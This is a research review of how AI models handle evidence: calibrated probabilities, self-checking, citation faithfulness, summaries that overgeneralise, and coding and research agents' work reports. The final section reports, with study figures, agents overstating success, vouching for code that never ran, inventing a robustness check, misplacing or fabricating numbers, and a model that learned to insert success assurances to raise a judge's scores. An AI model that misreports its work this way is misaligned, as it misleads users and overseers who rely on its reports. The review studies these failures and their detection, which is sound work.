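Good probabilities should help a researcher decide what to test next. Igoe and colleagues gave models 16 possible experiments with hidden results and had them choose which results to reveal. They measured the benefit as a drop in entropy, the measure of uncertainty introduced in the theory section. A probability of 50% has an entropy of 1 bit, and a probability of 80% or 20% has about 0.72 bits. An experiment that is equally likely to move a belief from 50% to 80% or to 20% therefore reduces entropy by about 0.28 bits.

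To estimate this value in advance, the researchers trained another model to write a hypothetical positive and negative result for each experiment. Ibis0 then stated its probabilities given each result, and a program picked the experiment with the largest expected drop in entropy. The first experiment chosen this way yielded 0.155 bits, compared with 0.023 for a random choice and at most 0.062 for models that just named an experiment. The paper reports the difference from those models as a 2.5-fold gain. The gain depends on this calculation, because Ibis0 did no better than the other models when it just named an experiment.

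The comparison somewhat favours the calculated choices, because Igoe and colleagues measured the information from every method with the Ibis0 classifier, which had also guided the calculation. An experiment that greatly changes the classifier's output doesn't necessarily reveal the most about the truth. On the probability assigned to the correct conclusion, the calculation method was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5. For the drug experiments, the best methods of both kinds were about equal even in information gained.

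### Moving to a new field

If training against outcomes taught a general skill at judging evidence, it should help in a field the model has not practised. Igoe and colleagues tested this by training the classifier on two of the three fields and testing it on the third. It kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration from training on all three, but essentially none of the improvement in discrimination. Its Brier score was 0.234 for the disabled genes, 0.254 for the drugs and 0.299 for the genetic associations. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, and lower is better, so the classifier clearly beat that only for the disabled genes.

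Even the calibration result may partly reflect the benchmark's design. Half the hypotheses in every field are true, so a model that has learned this from two fields can apply it to the third without getting any better at reading the evidence. Igoe and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. A fairer test would use a new field where, for example, only a tenth of the hypotheses were true.

### When a model's check of its own answer adds information

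Experiments take time and money, so developers may be tempted to let a model grade itself. This could help if models recognise a right answer more reliably than they produce one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied this difference in *The Future of Facts* by fine-tuning eight open models on paraphrases of invented facts, such as the claim that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models could say whether a proposed cure was right before they could name the cure themselves. When they were then trained on unrelated facts, they also kept the ability to check a cure for longer than the ability to name it.

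A model can therefore use knowledge when checking a claim that it misses when answering a question. Davidson and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they asked GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. The models could neither state nor check the most obscure facts, and did both well for the best-covered ones. The gap between stating and checking was widest for facts with moderate coverage.

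For basketball games around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores that the researchers proposed and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If it checked its own answers equally well, it would judge

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 84%

of them correctly. Davidson and colleagues define the gain from self-checking as this figure minus the share of answers that were right to begin with, here 34 points.

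That measure can show a large gain even when the model's check contains no information. A model that answers 20% of questions correctly and then rejects every answer judges 80% of them correctly, a gain of 60 points. A better test is whether the model accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. GPT-5.4 accepted 80% of correct scores and 12% of incorrect ones, a likelihood ratio of 6.7. If these rates held for its own answers, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an 87% chance once the model accepted it.

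These results may well not hold when a model checks its own answers. The researchers supplied the incorrect scores, whereas a model already finds its own mistakes plausible. On the American pop charts, GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the stated rank a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random top-ten song, which hints at this problem. If a model accepts its own errors as often as its correct answers, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the check adds nothing. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether models improve by checking their own answers.

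Even an informative self-check is not a test in the sense used here, because it draws on the same weights and makes no new observation. The difference is clearest when facts change. Davidson and colleagues trained models to replace an old answer with a new one. The models gave the new answer to an open question, but when asked to check, they confirmed both the old answer and the new one. A model that had learned a wrong melting point and later its correction might likewise confirm both figures, whereas measuring with a thermometer would support only the correct one.

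Asking a second model is a limited check, because models that learned from much the same text do not make independent errors. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each over 90% accurate on share prices, but their errors coincided more than twice as often as they would by chance.

### Better probabilities or knowledge of status

Training against outcomes clearly improves a model's stated probabilities. The evidence that it teaches evidential status is much weaker, partly because EDB-Bio has no contrast in status to learn from. The dataset's evidence is all published measurements, with no rumours or guesses, and the deciding result is always missing, so the model has to infer whether each hypothesis is true. Ibis0 can learn how strongly one measurement bears on another question, which is a useful part of judging evidence, but not how a measured claim differs from one that people merely repeat.

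The genetic associations show how hard it is to tell from a probability what it is based on. The Ibis0 classifier gave the correct conclusion an average probability of 73% before seeing any evidence, and only 78% after seeing 16 results. Most of its confidence came from its weights, perhaps through regularities in how researchers had built the data. A biologist who saw only the 78% might think that the 16 studies had established the conclusion.

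The variant that reasons first does describe its evidence. In one example, it had to judge whether the drug belumosudil lowers the activity of a certain gene in bowel cancer cells. Its reasoning cited evidence that the drug had raised the gene's activity in two other kinds of cell, questioned a label that listed another drug as working in the same way, and gave the hypothesis a 20% probability. The hidden result showed an increase, so the hypothesis was wrong. The account is sensible, but the reward depended only on the final 20%, not on whether the account was accurate.

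Igoe and colleagues suggest using their approach to study how models respond to flawed methods, missing details and conflicts of interest. That would bring outcome training closer to teaching evidential status. If the evidence mixed measured values with less accurate estimates, training with a proper score could teach the model to rely more on the measured values, but not to tell a user which values were measured and which were estimated. To teach that, developers would need a second score that compares what the model says about its evidence with a record of where each value came from.

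## Citation studies: does the cited source support the claim, and was it used?

A citation seems to show what a claim is based on, which a probability does not. Suppose a model with web search writes "Benzoic acid melts at 122 °C" and cites a page of an online chemistry handbook. The page has to exist, which a reader can check by opening the link, and it has to give 122 °C for benzoic acid, not for a related compound. Even if it does, the model may not have relied on the page, since it could have learned the figure in training and added the citation afterwards. The figure on the page may also not come from a measurement.

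Reading the page shows whether it exists and supports the sentence, but not whether the model used it. To test that, someone could change the figure on the page to 132 °C, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. To find out whether anyone measured the melting point, the reader has to follow the handbook's references. Whether the model used the page is independent of whether the figure was tested, so a model can honestly rely on a page whose figure nobody ever checked.

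### How researchers score support

Most of this research is about support. Rashkin and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a standard called attribution to identified sources. A sentence meets it if a reader would agree that "according to this source", the sentence holds. Bohnet and colleagues (2022) made this a task, *Attributed Question Answering*, in which a system has to return an answer together with evidence for it. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, scored longer answers with two measures:

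citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support / all sentences

citation precision = citations that contribute support / all citations

A citation contributes if a sentence's cited sources together support it and the source in question is either enough alone or needed alongside the others. Suppose an answer has four sentences. Three have one citation each, and two of those citations support their sentences. Recall is 2/4, or 50%, and precision is 2/3, or 67%. Deleting the citation that doesn't support its sentence would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 50%.

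Neither measure depends on whether a citation is useful. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents and putting them in the model's context.) The answer has five citations, all for the words "novel" and "the choice", and none for "three months", the one fact the user wanted. Its precision could still be perfect.

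### Sources that do not exist

Reference lists in scientific papers show how many invented sources get past human authors. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The share they could not find was stable until late 2022 and then rose. By August 2025 it had risen above the earlier level by 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in the journal archive PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social science and law papers. If those trends lasted to December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

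That total is an estimate of the excess, because the method cannot identify which of the missing references a model made up. The comparison with earlier years is still valuable, since tools that flag individual references can be badly wrong. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), an audit of 50 survey papers about language models, first put the share of fabricated references at 17%. Reading the reference lists from the papers' source files lowered the figure to about 0.14%, because most of the apparent fabrications had come from errors in extracting and classifying the citations.

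Published papers contain only the fabricated citations that their authors did not remove. Fabrication is more common in models' own output. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of the web addresses models cite are fabricated.

### Real pages that do not support the claim

Once a link works, the more common problem is that the page doesn't contain the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with web search. Their software fetched every cited page, and another model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the specific facts. The table gives the percentage of citations that passed each check for five of the models.

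| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

A reader who clicks a link and glances at the page would therefore accept many citations that fail on closer reading.

The scoring probably makes the figures in the last column too low. Onweller and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported when the judge was uncertain. They also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so a model that cited only its last sentence could fail on the others. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* describes a different benchmark, on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Nobody has run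 both methods on the same reports, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the scoring.

More searching made the citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload, but longer searches may also lead to more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

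### Correct citations and faithful ones

Wallat and colleagues call a citation *correct* if the document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the model also retrieved the document and the document causally affected the statement. A model asked for the capital of Germany may cite a document that names Berlin because it took the answer from that document, or because it already had the answer and searched for a document that supported it. They call the second case *post-rationalisation*, and its output is identical to that of the first.

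One way to measure reliance is to take the document away. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines a score for this:

reliance = P(claim | document present) − P(claim | document removed)

If a model gives "122 °C" a probability of 95% with the handbook page in its context and 94% without it, the page added one percentage point. A small increase doesn't prove that the model ignored the page, since another page in the context may contain the same figure.

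Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model cites the documents it used. They gave Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to answer from documents, real questions with five documents in its context. They then copied a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different document and asked again. The phrase adds no information, so a model that cites the document it used should not start citing the altered one.

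The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document, 57% when it was a relevant document the model had left uncited, and 55% when it was one the model had cited for something else. These percentages cover only the reruns in which the original statement appeared again.

*The Deterministic Horizon* reports that up to 57% of citations in current systems are post-rationalised, and Wallat and colleagues' own abstract is easy to read that way. But the 57% is how often one model cited planted material in one version of the test, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary citations are post-rationalised.

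Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5 7B and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still among the sources provided.

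With relevant but uncited passages, this happened for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The control rate here is zero by design, since removing the planted words restores the original prompt. The control made a large difference for passages the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. The model cited the altered passage somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time, but it had done so 100% of the time before the change. Counting only citations attached to the right sentence gave 11% to 20%. Wallat and colleagues found 55% for such documents, but they used no control of this kind.

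Khan and Bhuyan describe roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions as unfaithful, but their experiment supports a weaker claim. The model may have taken its answer from the Ledger article both times, in which case its original citation was faithful and only the second one was wrong. As they acknowledge, the cartoon summary also contained the claim's words after the change, so there was some justification for citing it when the model was told to answer from the passages. The test shows that word matching influences which source a model cites, but not how often an ordinary citation names a source the model did not use. Comparing activations with and without a document has not settled that for individual answers either.

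Rewarding correct answers did not fix the problem. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained this way from the same Qwen model. None followed the planted words significantly less often than the original model, and one, R-Search, followed them about 3 points more often on the web questions. The experiment would probably have detected a change of 7 points. The agents could not run their own searches during the test, so their citations might be better in normal use. But such a reward does not penalise citing the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the planting test in training to penalise a model whenever its citation follows the planted words.

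### GenProve: labelling quotation and inference

An ordinary citation doesn't show how the source supports the sentence. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add this information as it writes. After each sentence, the model lists one or more triples, each naming a document, a sentence in that document and a relation. The relation is *quotation* if the answer copies or closely paraphrases the source, *compression* if it condenses longer material, and *inference* if it draws a conclusion that the source implies but doesn't state.

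Suppose sentence 6 of document 0 gives the melting point of benzoic acid as 122 °C, and sentence 3 of document 1 gives an oven's temperature as 130 °C. The answer "Benzoic acid melts at 122 °C" would have the triple (0, 6, quotation). The answer "The benzoic acid in the oven will melt" would have two, (0, 6, inference) and (1, 3, inference).

For training data, Wei and colleagues took existing questions with several source documents and long answers. GPT-4o proposed triples for each sentence, three annotators removed unusable examples, and three experts checked whether the cited sentences were sufficient and the relations correct. The dataset, ReFInE, has 12,540 instances for the first stage of training, 5,256 for the second and 4,838 for testing. These instances are probably individual triples rather than whole answers, because Wei and colleagues count 11,467 tagged sentences at about four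 per answer, which makes only about 2,900 answers.

In the first stage, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B to reproduce the reference answers with their triples. The second stage used reinforcement learning, with the reward

α · (similarity to the reference text) + β · (agreement with the reference triples)

where α and β set the balance. For similarity, a program paired each sentence with the closest one in the reference and measured how much wording they shared. For agreement, it used the *F1 score*, which combines precision *P*, the share of the model's triples that are right, with recall *R*, the share of the reference triples that the model found:

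F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A triple counts as correct only if all three parts match. If the reference has two triples and the model gives both but labels one as compression instead of inference, *P*, *R* and F1 are all 50%.

The table shows F1 on the test set, along with ratings from 0 to 5 that three human experts gave to each type of triple in a sample of 200 answers.

| Model | F1 (%) | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
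|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 51.2 | 4.16 | 2.57 | 1.94 |
| GLM-4.5 | 44.6 | 3.59 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9 | 3.95 | 1.28 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 8B, before training | 32.5 | 3.36 | 0.82 | 1.26 |
| GPT-5 | 17.9 | 3.22 | 2.33 | 0.63 |

Finding the right document was easier than finding the right sentences and relations. When Wei and colleagues scored only the documents, GenProve's F1 was 92.4%.

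Nearly all the improvement in F1 came from the first stage, imitation, which brought it to 50.5%. Reinforcement learning added less than a point, though it raised another model's overall rating of the answers from 2.62 to 3.14 out of 5. Without the reward for similar wording, F1 rose to 60.3% but the answers got worse. GenProve beat larger models partly because it was trained on this dataset's way of labelling, while they were given only definitions and an example in the prompt.

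Inference was the hardest relation for every model in the table except the untrained Qwen. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning involved, since an inferred sentence may share fewer words with its source than a quoted one and may depend on several sentences in different documents. The data and the scoring probably contributed too. Quotation is the most common relation in all three parts of the dataset, so models had fewer examples of the others to learn from. Raters also gave a relation zero if the reference used it and the model did not, so a model that found the right sentences but labelled them all as quotations would score zero for inference. The relations also overlap, since both a quotation and a compression may be a paraphrase.

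The inference label is the closest thing in these studies to a marker of evidential status, because it identifies claims that the source does not state outright. With the other labels, readers have to judge evidential status from the source itself, since a sentence copied from a lab report and one copied from a rumour are both labelled as quotations. There is also no label for a claim with no source. Wei and colleagues based their scheme on an earlier one that had a fourth category, "Other", but they dropped it as rare and ambiguous. They also discarded examples whose sources did not support the answer. GenProve therefore had no examples of how to mark a claim as self-generated. The reward compares GenProve's triples with a reference, so the triples show what the model actually used no better than ordinary citations do.

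### Findings that grow broader in summaries

None of the audits checked whether the claims in the cited sources were based on tests. That would require tracing each claim through the source's own references until they reached a measurement or there were no more references to follow. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link every key claim to specific evidence, which would at least shorten the search.

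Even when a source reports a test, a summary can drop the details that show what the test established. One abstract used in a study published in 2025 reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B summarised this as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, leaving out the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks. A reader could follow a citation to the right paper and find that it supports a narrower claim.

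The example comes from *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, in which Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals, which were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it made a claim about a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), put a past result in the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries had one, after a plain request and after one that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

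| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made overly broad summaries more likely for every model tested this way except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have encouraged them, just as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. Summaries were much less likely to be too broad when the researchers minimized the randomness of the model's output.

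Medical experts had also summarized the full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, and their summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. But experts writing for other experts set a high standard, and a university press office might do no better than the models.

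Peters and Chin-Yee counted even small changes, such as turning "was associated with" into "is associated with". They judged only whether the summary went beyond the text, not whether the broader claim was true, which it may well be. That is the right comparison for evidential status, because the trial did not test the broader claim, and the part the summary added is at best inferred.

Their models date from early 2025 or before. The closest follow-up tests current systems on a different task, writing reports that draw on many sources. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) extracted the main conclusions from each report. One agent then searched the cited documents for support, and another searched them for exceptions and contrary results. A judge model scored each conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5, and the researchers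 consider scores of 3 or more materially misleading. On questions about AI research, the share of conclusions with such scores was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Many of these cases are debatable, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more.

This is partly because the models hadn't read most of what they cited. Luna opened only 19% of its cited pages and Sonnet 5 only 2%. Luna otherwise worked almost entirely from search snippets, typically under 600 characters, which may well leave out a study's limits. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore gave both models the full text of the documents, instructions to match their claims to the evidence, or both. The table shows the percentage of conclusions that still scored 3 or more.

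| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29 | 61 |
| Web search and instructions | 26 | 44 |
| Full documents | 23 | 51 |
| Full documents and instructions | 12 | 25 |

The revised conclusions often kept the same main point and added the missing conditions. The models had each study's limits in the full text, but mostly reported them only when Singha Roy and colleagues told them to.

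## Observation of working agents: did they run the tests they report?

When an agent reports that 225 tests passed, anyone with the log of its commands and their output can check the claim. Researchers who compared many such reports with the logs found that agents sometimes reported work they never did, but more often did real work and overstated what it showed.

### Reports that agents took back

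Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They call a report unfaithful if it contains a false or unsupported claim about the agent's own actions or results. They looked for exchanges in which a user objected to a claim and the agent then conceded the point, and found 395 disputed claims. They compared each claim with the log and could establish what was wrong with 339, which they sorted into eleven subtypes in four categories. Some claims belong to more than one category.

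| Category | Claims | Share (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3 | "All changes are in place", though two of the page's controls were unchanged |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3 | A count of 14 pending tasks, when the folder held ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4 | Blaming one component for silent audio, though no test had isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3 | Calling a new fix "deployed and healthy" after a health check on the old version |

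In the largest subtype, with 110 claims, the agent called work complete when part of it was missing. Another subtype, with 56 claims, bears more directly on evidential status because the agent treated a real but limited result as proof of something further. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program that would use it, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent inferred that the plugin would start normally with the real program and assured the user that it would, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt.

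Agents sometimes misread the result of a check. One agent filtered the output of a program that looks for errors in code and kept only the line showing that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but that line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error. Such mistakes were less common. Of the 339 claims, 21 misstated the result of a check, and 13 misstated what the agent had done or when.

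These numbers don't show how often agents misreport, because a case entered the collection only if a user noticed the problem and the agent admitted it. The share of each kind of misreport may also be skewed, because users soon discover that a feature doesn't work but may never learn that the agent skipped a test if the code works.

An agent's concession is also weak evidence that its original claim was wrong, since the agent may give in to a mistaken user. Yang and colleagues therefore checked the log and set aside the 56 claims that they could not confirm or refute from it.

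To estimate how often reports contain unfaithful claims, they drew a separate random sample of 435 reports, whether or not anyone had objected to them. One author compared each report with the log and another verified the result. They counted a claim as unfaithful only if it contradicted the log or went beyond what the log supported, so a missing test alone was not enough. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%) and three or more in 57.

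The 37% figure applies only to the sampled reports, not to coding agents in general. The developers worked on public projects and had chosen to share their logs, so the sample includes no company software. The figure may also be too low for these reports, because claims did not count as unfaithful if the log was inconclusive.

### Vouching for code that never ran

In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents had to build or improve other agents, such as one that repairs bugs in software projects. The researchers compared each final report with the log, the delivered files and the feedback the coding agent had received. They counted a report as unsupported only if these records contradicted it.

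The records contradicted 6 of the 42 final reports on building an agent from scratch and 3 of the 19 on raising an existing agent's score. In four of the six from-scratch reports, the agent vouched for code, or for a way of running it, that had never run in its final form.

One of the four came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had built a program for repairing bugs. The model reported that the final version produced the required output on both practice cases, but the file it delivered differs from every version it had run. It probably tested an earlier version, edited the file and assumed the result still held.

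The claim may have been true, since a late edit can be harmless. The program scored 27.7 out of 100 on hidden cases, so it worked at least in part. But the agent only inferred that the program succeeded on the practice cases, and reported this as tested. A user could discover this only by comparing the delivered file with the versions in the log.

Other reports contradicted feedback that the agent had already received. Qwen3.6 reported that its web-research agent was complete and validated and that all citations resolved. One round earlier, a grader had given both practice cases 5 out of 100 and found no matching citations.

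All nine contradicted reports were among the 40 that claimed the work was complete, rather than the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that readers should check claims of success more carefully than admissions of failure.

Some of the agents that the models had modified also misreported their work. Wang and colleagues examined 33 such agents on six hidden cases each, and 13 made at least one claim that their own records contradicted. One reported that a file change had been applied exactly once, when the record showed that it had never been applied.

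These rates are not comparable with the 37% from SWE-chat, because Yang and colleagues also counted claims that merely went beyond the evidence, and their agents were doing ordinary development work.

### Invented numbers and misplaced ones

Research agents run experiments and write papers about them, so a false report can enter the scientific record. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues, using their 2025 benchmark MLR-Bench, found fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of the cases inspected. That figure comes from older agents and combines results that were never produced with results that were produced but invalid.

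Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried to distinguish invented numbers from real numbers that an agent had assigned to the wrong experiment. They used the released files of a newer benchmark, *Into the Unknown*, in which nine agents each wrote follow-up papers on 15 open scientific problems. A grading model had passed 21 of the 135 papers for research integrity. Most failures were mismatches between the paper and the work, such as a claim of 400 rounds of training when the log shows 320. The grader almost never found overt cheating, such as results written directly into the code.

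The researchers then labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. For each, the annotator saw the surrounding text and the three best-matching entries in the agent's result files, and could open other files as well. Of the 256 numbers, 45 turned out to be settings or extraction errors. The remaining 211 had these labels:

| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Traceable to the result that the paper describes | 158 |
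| Found only as a different result | 47 |
| Not found in the files | 6 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) did appear somewhere in the agent's files. The share is 81% after weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in the papers. In one paper, the agent reported a score of 0.9992 for its own method, but that score belonged to the method it was meant to beat. In another, it reported the result of a single run as the average of three. A second annotator labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed with the first on 94% of them, but both were among the study's authors.

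Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that misattribution is a major problem in this benchmark and that numbers with no source are a minority. Their own control weakens the claim about numbers with no source. They made reported numbers wrong by shifting them seven units in the last decimal place, and 88% still matched something in the files. An invented number could therefore easily match an unrelated entry by chance and be labelled as misattributed. For example, the only match for one reported "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 was a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds.

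The altered numbers were close to real results, so they may match more often than invented ones would. Even so, the 81% probably overstates misattribution. A number that appears nowhere is not necessarily invented, because the agent may have calculated it without saving it. The 0.9992 example is more convincing, because the file entry records the same quantity for a competing method.

### An invented check with full marks

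Agents can also invent a check that supports their result. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 runs, in which eight systems each attempted 100 research tasks. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored two texts, by Dugdale and Estabrook, on how much they relied on environmental or hereditary explanations.

The agent reported a "robustness check" in which it had supposedly catalogued 30 environmental notes in Dugdale's text and 14 hereditary claims in Estabrook's, and used them to cross-check the scores. The code contained no such catalogue, only about ten features for each kind of explanation, with scores that the model itself had assigned. An automated grader still gave the work full marks on every criterion.

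The missing code doesn't quite prove that the model invented the check, because a model can count passages while reading. But robustness comes up in the log only where the model was drafting its report. The model also claimed to have read both texts in full, although its downloads had been cut short.

The grader had not compared the report with the code. Training an agent with such a grader would not penalize it for reporting a check it never ran, and might reward it for doing so.

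### Why agents misreport their work

Rewards for apparent success are a plausible cause. Yang and colleagues cite Tang and colleagues' suggestion that current training rewards correct code and completed tasks, while honest reporting is harder to measure. They also describe how Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate the output of tools, learned to insert assurances of success into that output, which raised its scores from a judging model without making its predictions more accurate. This explanation remains untested for coding agents, because no study here trained otherwise identical agents with and without such rewards.

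Long runs might also cause integrity failures, since they give an agent more versions and results to confuse. In *Into the Unknown*, the papers that passed the integrity check took a median of 2.3 hours and those that failed took 9.2. But some agents were both slower and less reliable on every kind of task. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues adjusted for the agent and the task, the estimated drop in integrity score for each unit of log-hours fell from 5.2 points to 0.6, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is evidence against running time as a cause in this benchmark, although hours are only a rough measure of how much an agent has to keep track of.

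An agent may still lose track of which result came from which run, much as models in the memory studies confused their own words with the user's. Both the misplaced 0.9992 and GPT-5.6 Sol's report on its edited program look like this kind of mistake.

Fei and colleagues report that in 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a serious flaw while reviewing its work and then delivered the work without fixing it. Losing track does not explain these cases, because the agent had just written down the problem. One agent called its main comparison "uninterpretable" because the competing model had barely learned anything, yet opened its abstract with that comparison. As in many of the prompting experiments, the model identified weak evidence but did not act on it. The 82.5% figure comes from an automated judge, and the researchers treat this family of failures as less certain than others because human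 annotators also found it harder to identify.

They attribute most failures to a missing "metacognitive loop", meaning that agents do not check and revise their output or question their approach. This describes the pattern well but does not explain it, and they did not test any way of adding the loop. Their data also suggest that inventing results and overstating them have partly different causes. Invented results appeared in 3 of 100 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and in 36 of 100 by Qwen3.7-max, while claims that the work did not support were about equally common in all eight systems.

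### Graders that read the log

Fei and colleagues built a judge that could open the code, data and logs to catch such inventions. On 50 runs that experts had labelled, it found 80.7% of the failures, compared with 63.5% for a model that received only the transcript, and it raised fewer false alarms. This judge also had a detailed checklist and could take many steps, so access to the files explains only part of the improvement.

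A model given the log can still miss many unfaithful claims. When Yang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both the report and the log and asked it to find unfaithful claims, it found 59.7% of them. They then used the same model to build FaithDetector, which extracts each claim from a report and compares it with the log, using their categories as a guide. It found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful, compared with 78.8% in the first test. In one case, it flagged an agent's report of "infinite scroll" because the list had a "Load more" button instead.

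The detector is sometimes too strict. It flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file, because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim, even though the file's existence was only inferred, because the command normally creates that file. Any grader of work reports needs a rule for when such an inference is good enough.

Graders can also differ in strictness. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the research papers with the same criteria, it passed 12, while the original grader had passed 6. Differences in the software around the two models may explain some of the gap.

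Yang and colleagues propose scoring an agent's report separately from its work during training. To test a grader, they suggest pairing the same piece of work with an overstated report, an accurate one and an overly cautious one. The grader should give the work the same score each time and score the accurate report highest. If developers penalised only false claims, an agent could do well by claiming almost nothing. An agent might also learn to phrase false claims in ways that the detector misses. The researchers have not tried their proposal in training.

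### Linking claims to the runs behind them

Software can do some of this checking without a language model. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that looks up each reported number in the agent's result files and then checks whether the matching entry describes the same quantity. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the words in the entry's label and file name:

score = shared words / √(distinct words in either × words around the number)

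Suppose nine relevant words surround a number and the entry has four, three of which are among those nine. Between them there are ten distinct words, so the score is 3/√90, or about 0.32. The program certifies the number only if the score is at least 0.12. It also repeats the calculation with up to ten slightly altered numbers, and the real number must score higher than all of them.

For example, one paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749. The program found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits" and certified the number. In another paper, a result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the program did not certify the result.

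The table compares this program with two alternatives on 129 labelled numbers, 94 of which were traceable. Claude Opus 5.5 received the same text and candidate entries as the human annotators.

| Method | Numbers accepted | Traceable among those accepted | Share of traceable numbers found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere in the files | 127 | 94 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 97 |
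| Matching program | 57 | 51 | 54 |
| Both Claude and the program | 52 | 51 | 54 |

Checking only that a number appears in the files is almost useless. Claude recognised nearly all the traceable numbers, but across the full set of 211 it also accepted 19 of the 47 misplaced ones. The program is more cautious, but more than half of the numbers it does not certify are traceable, so its failure to certify a number is no evidence that the claim is false. Certification also does not show that the experiment was sound.

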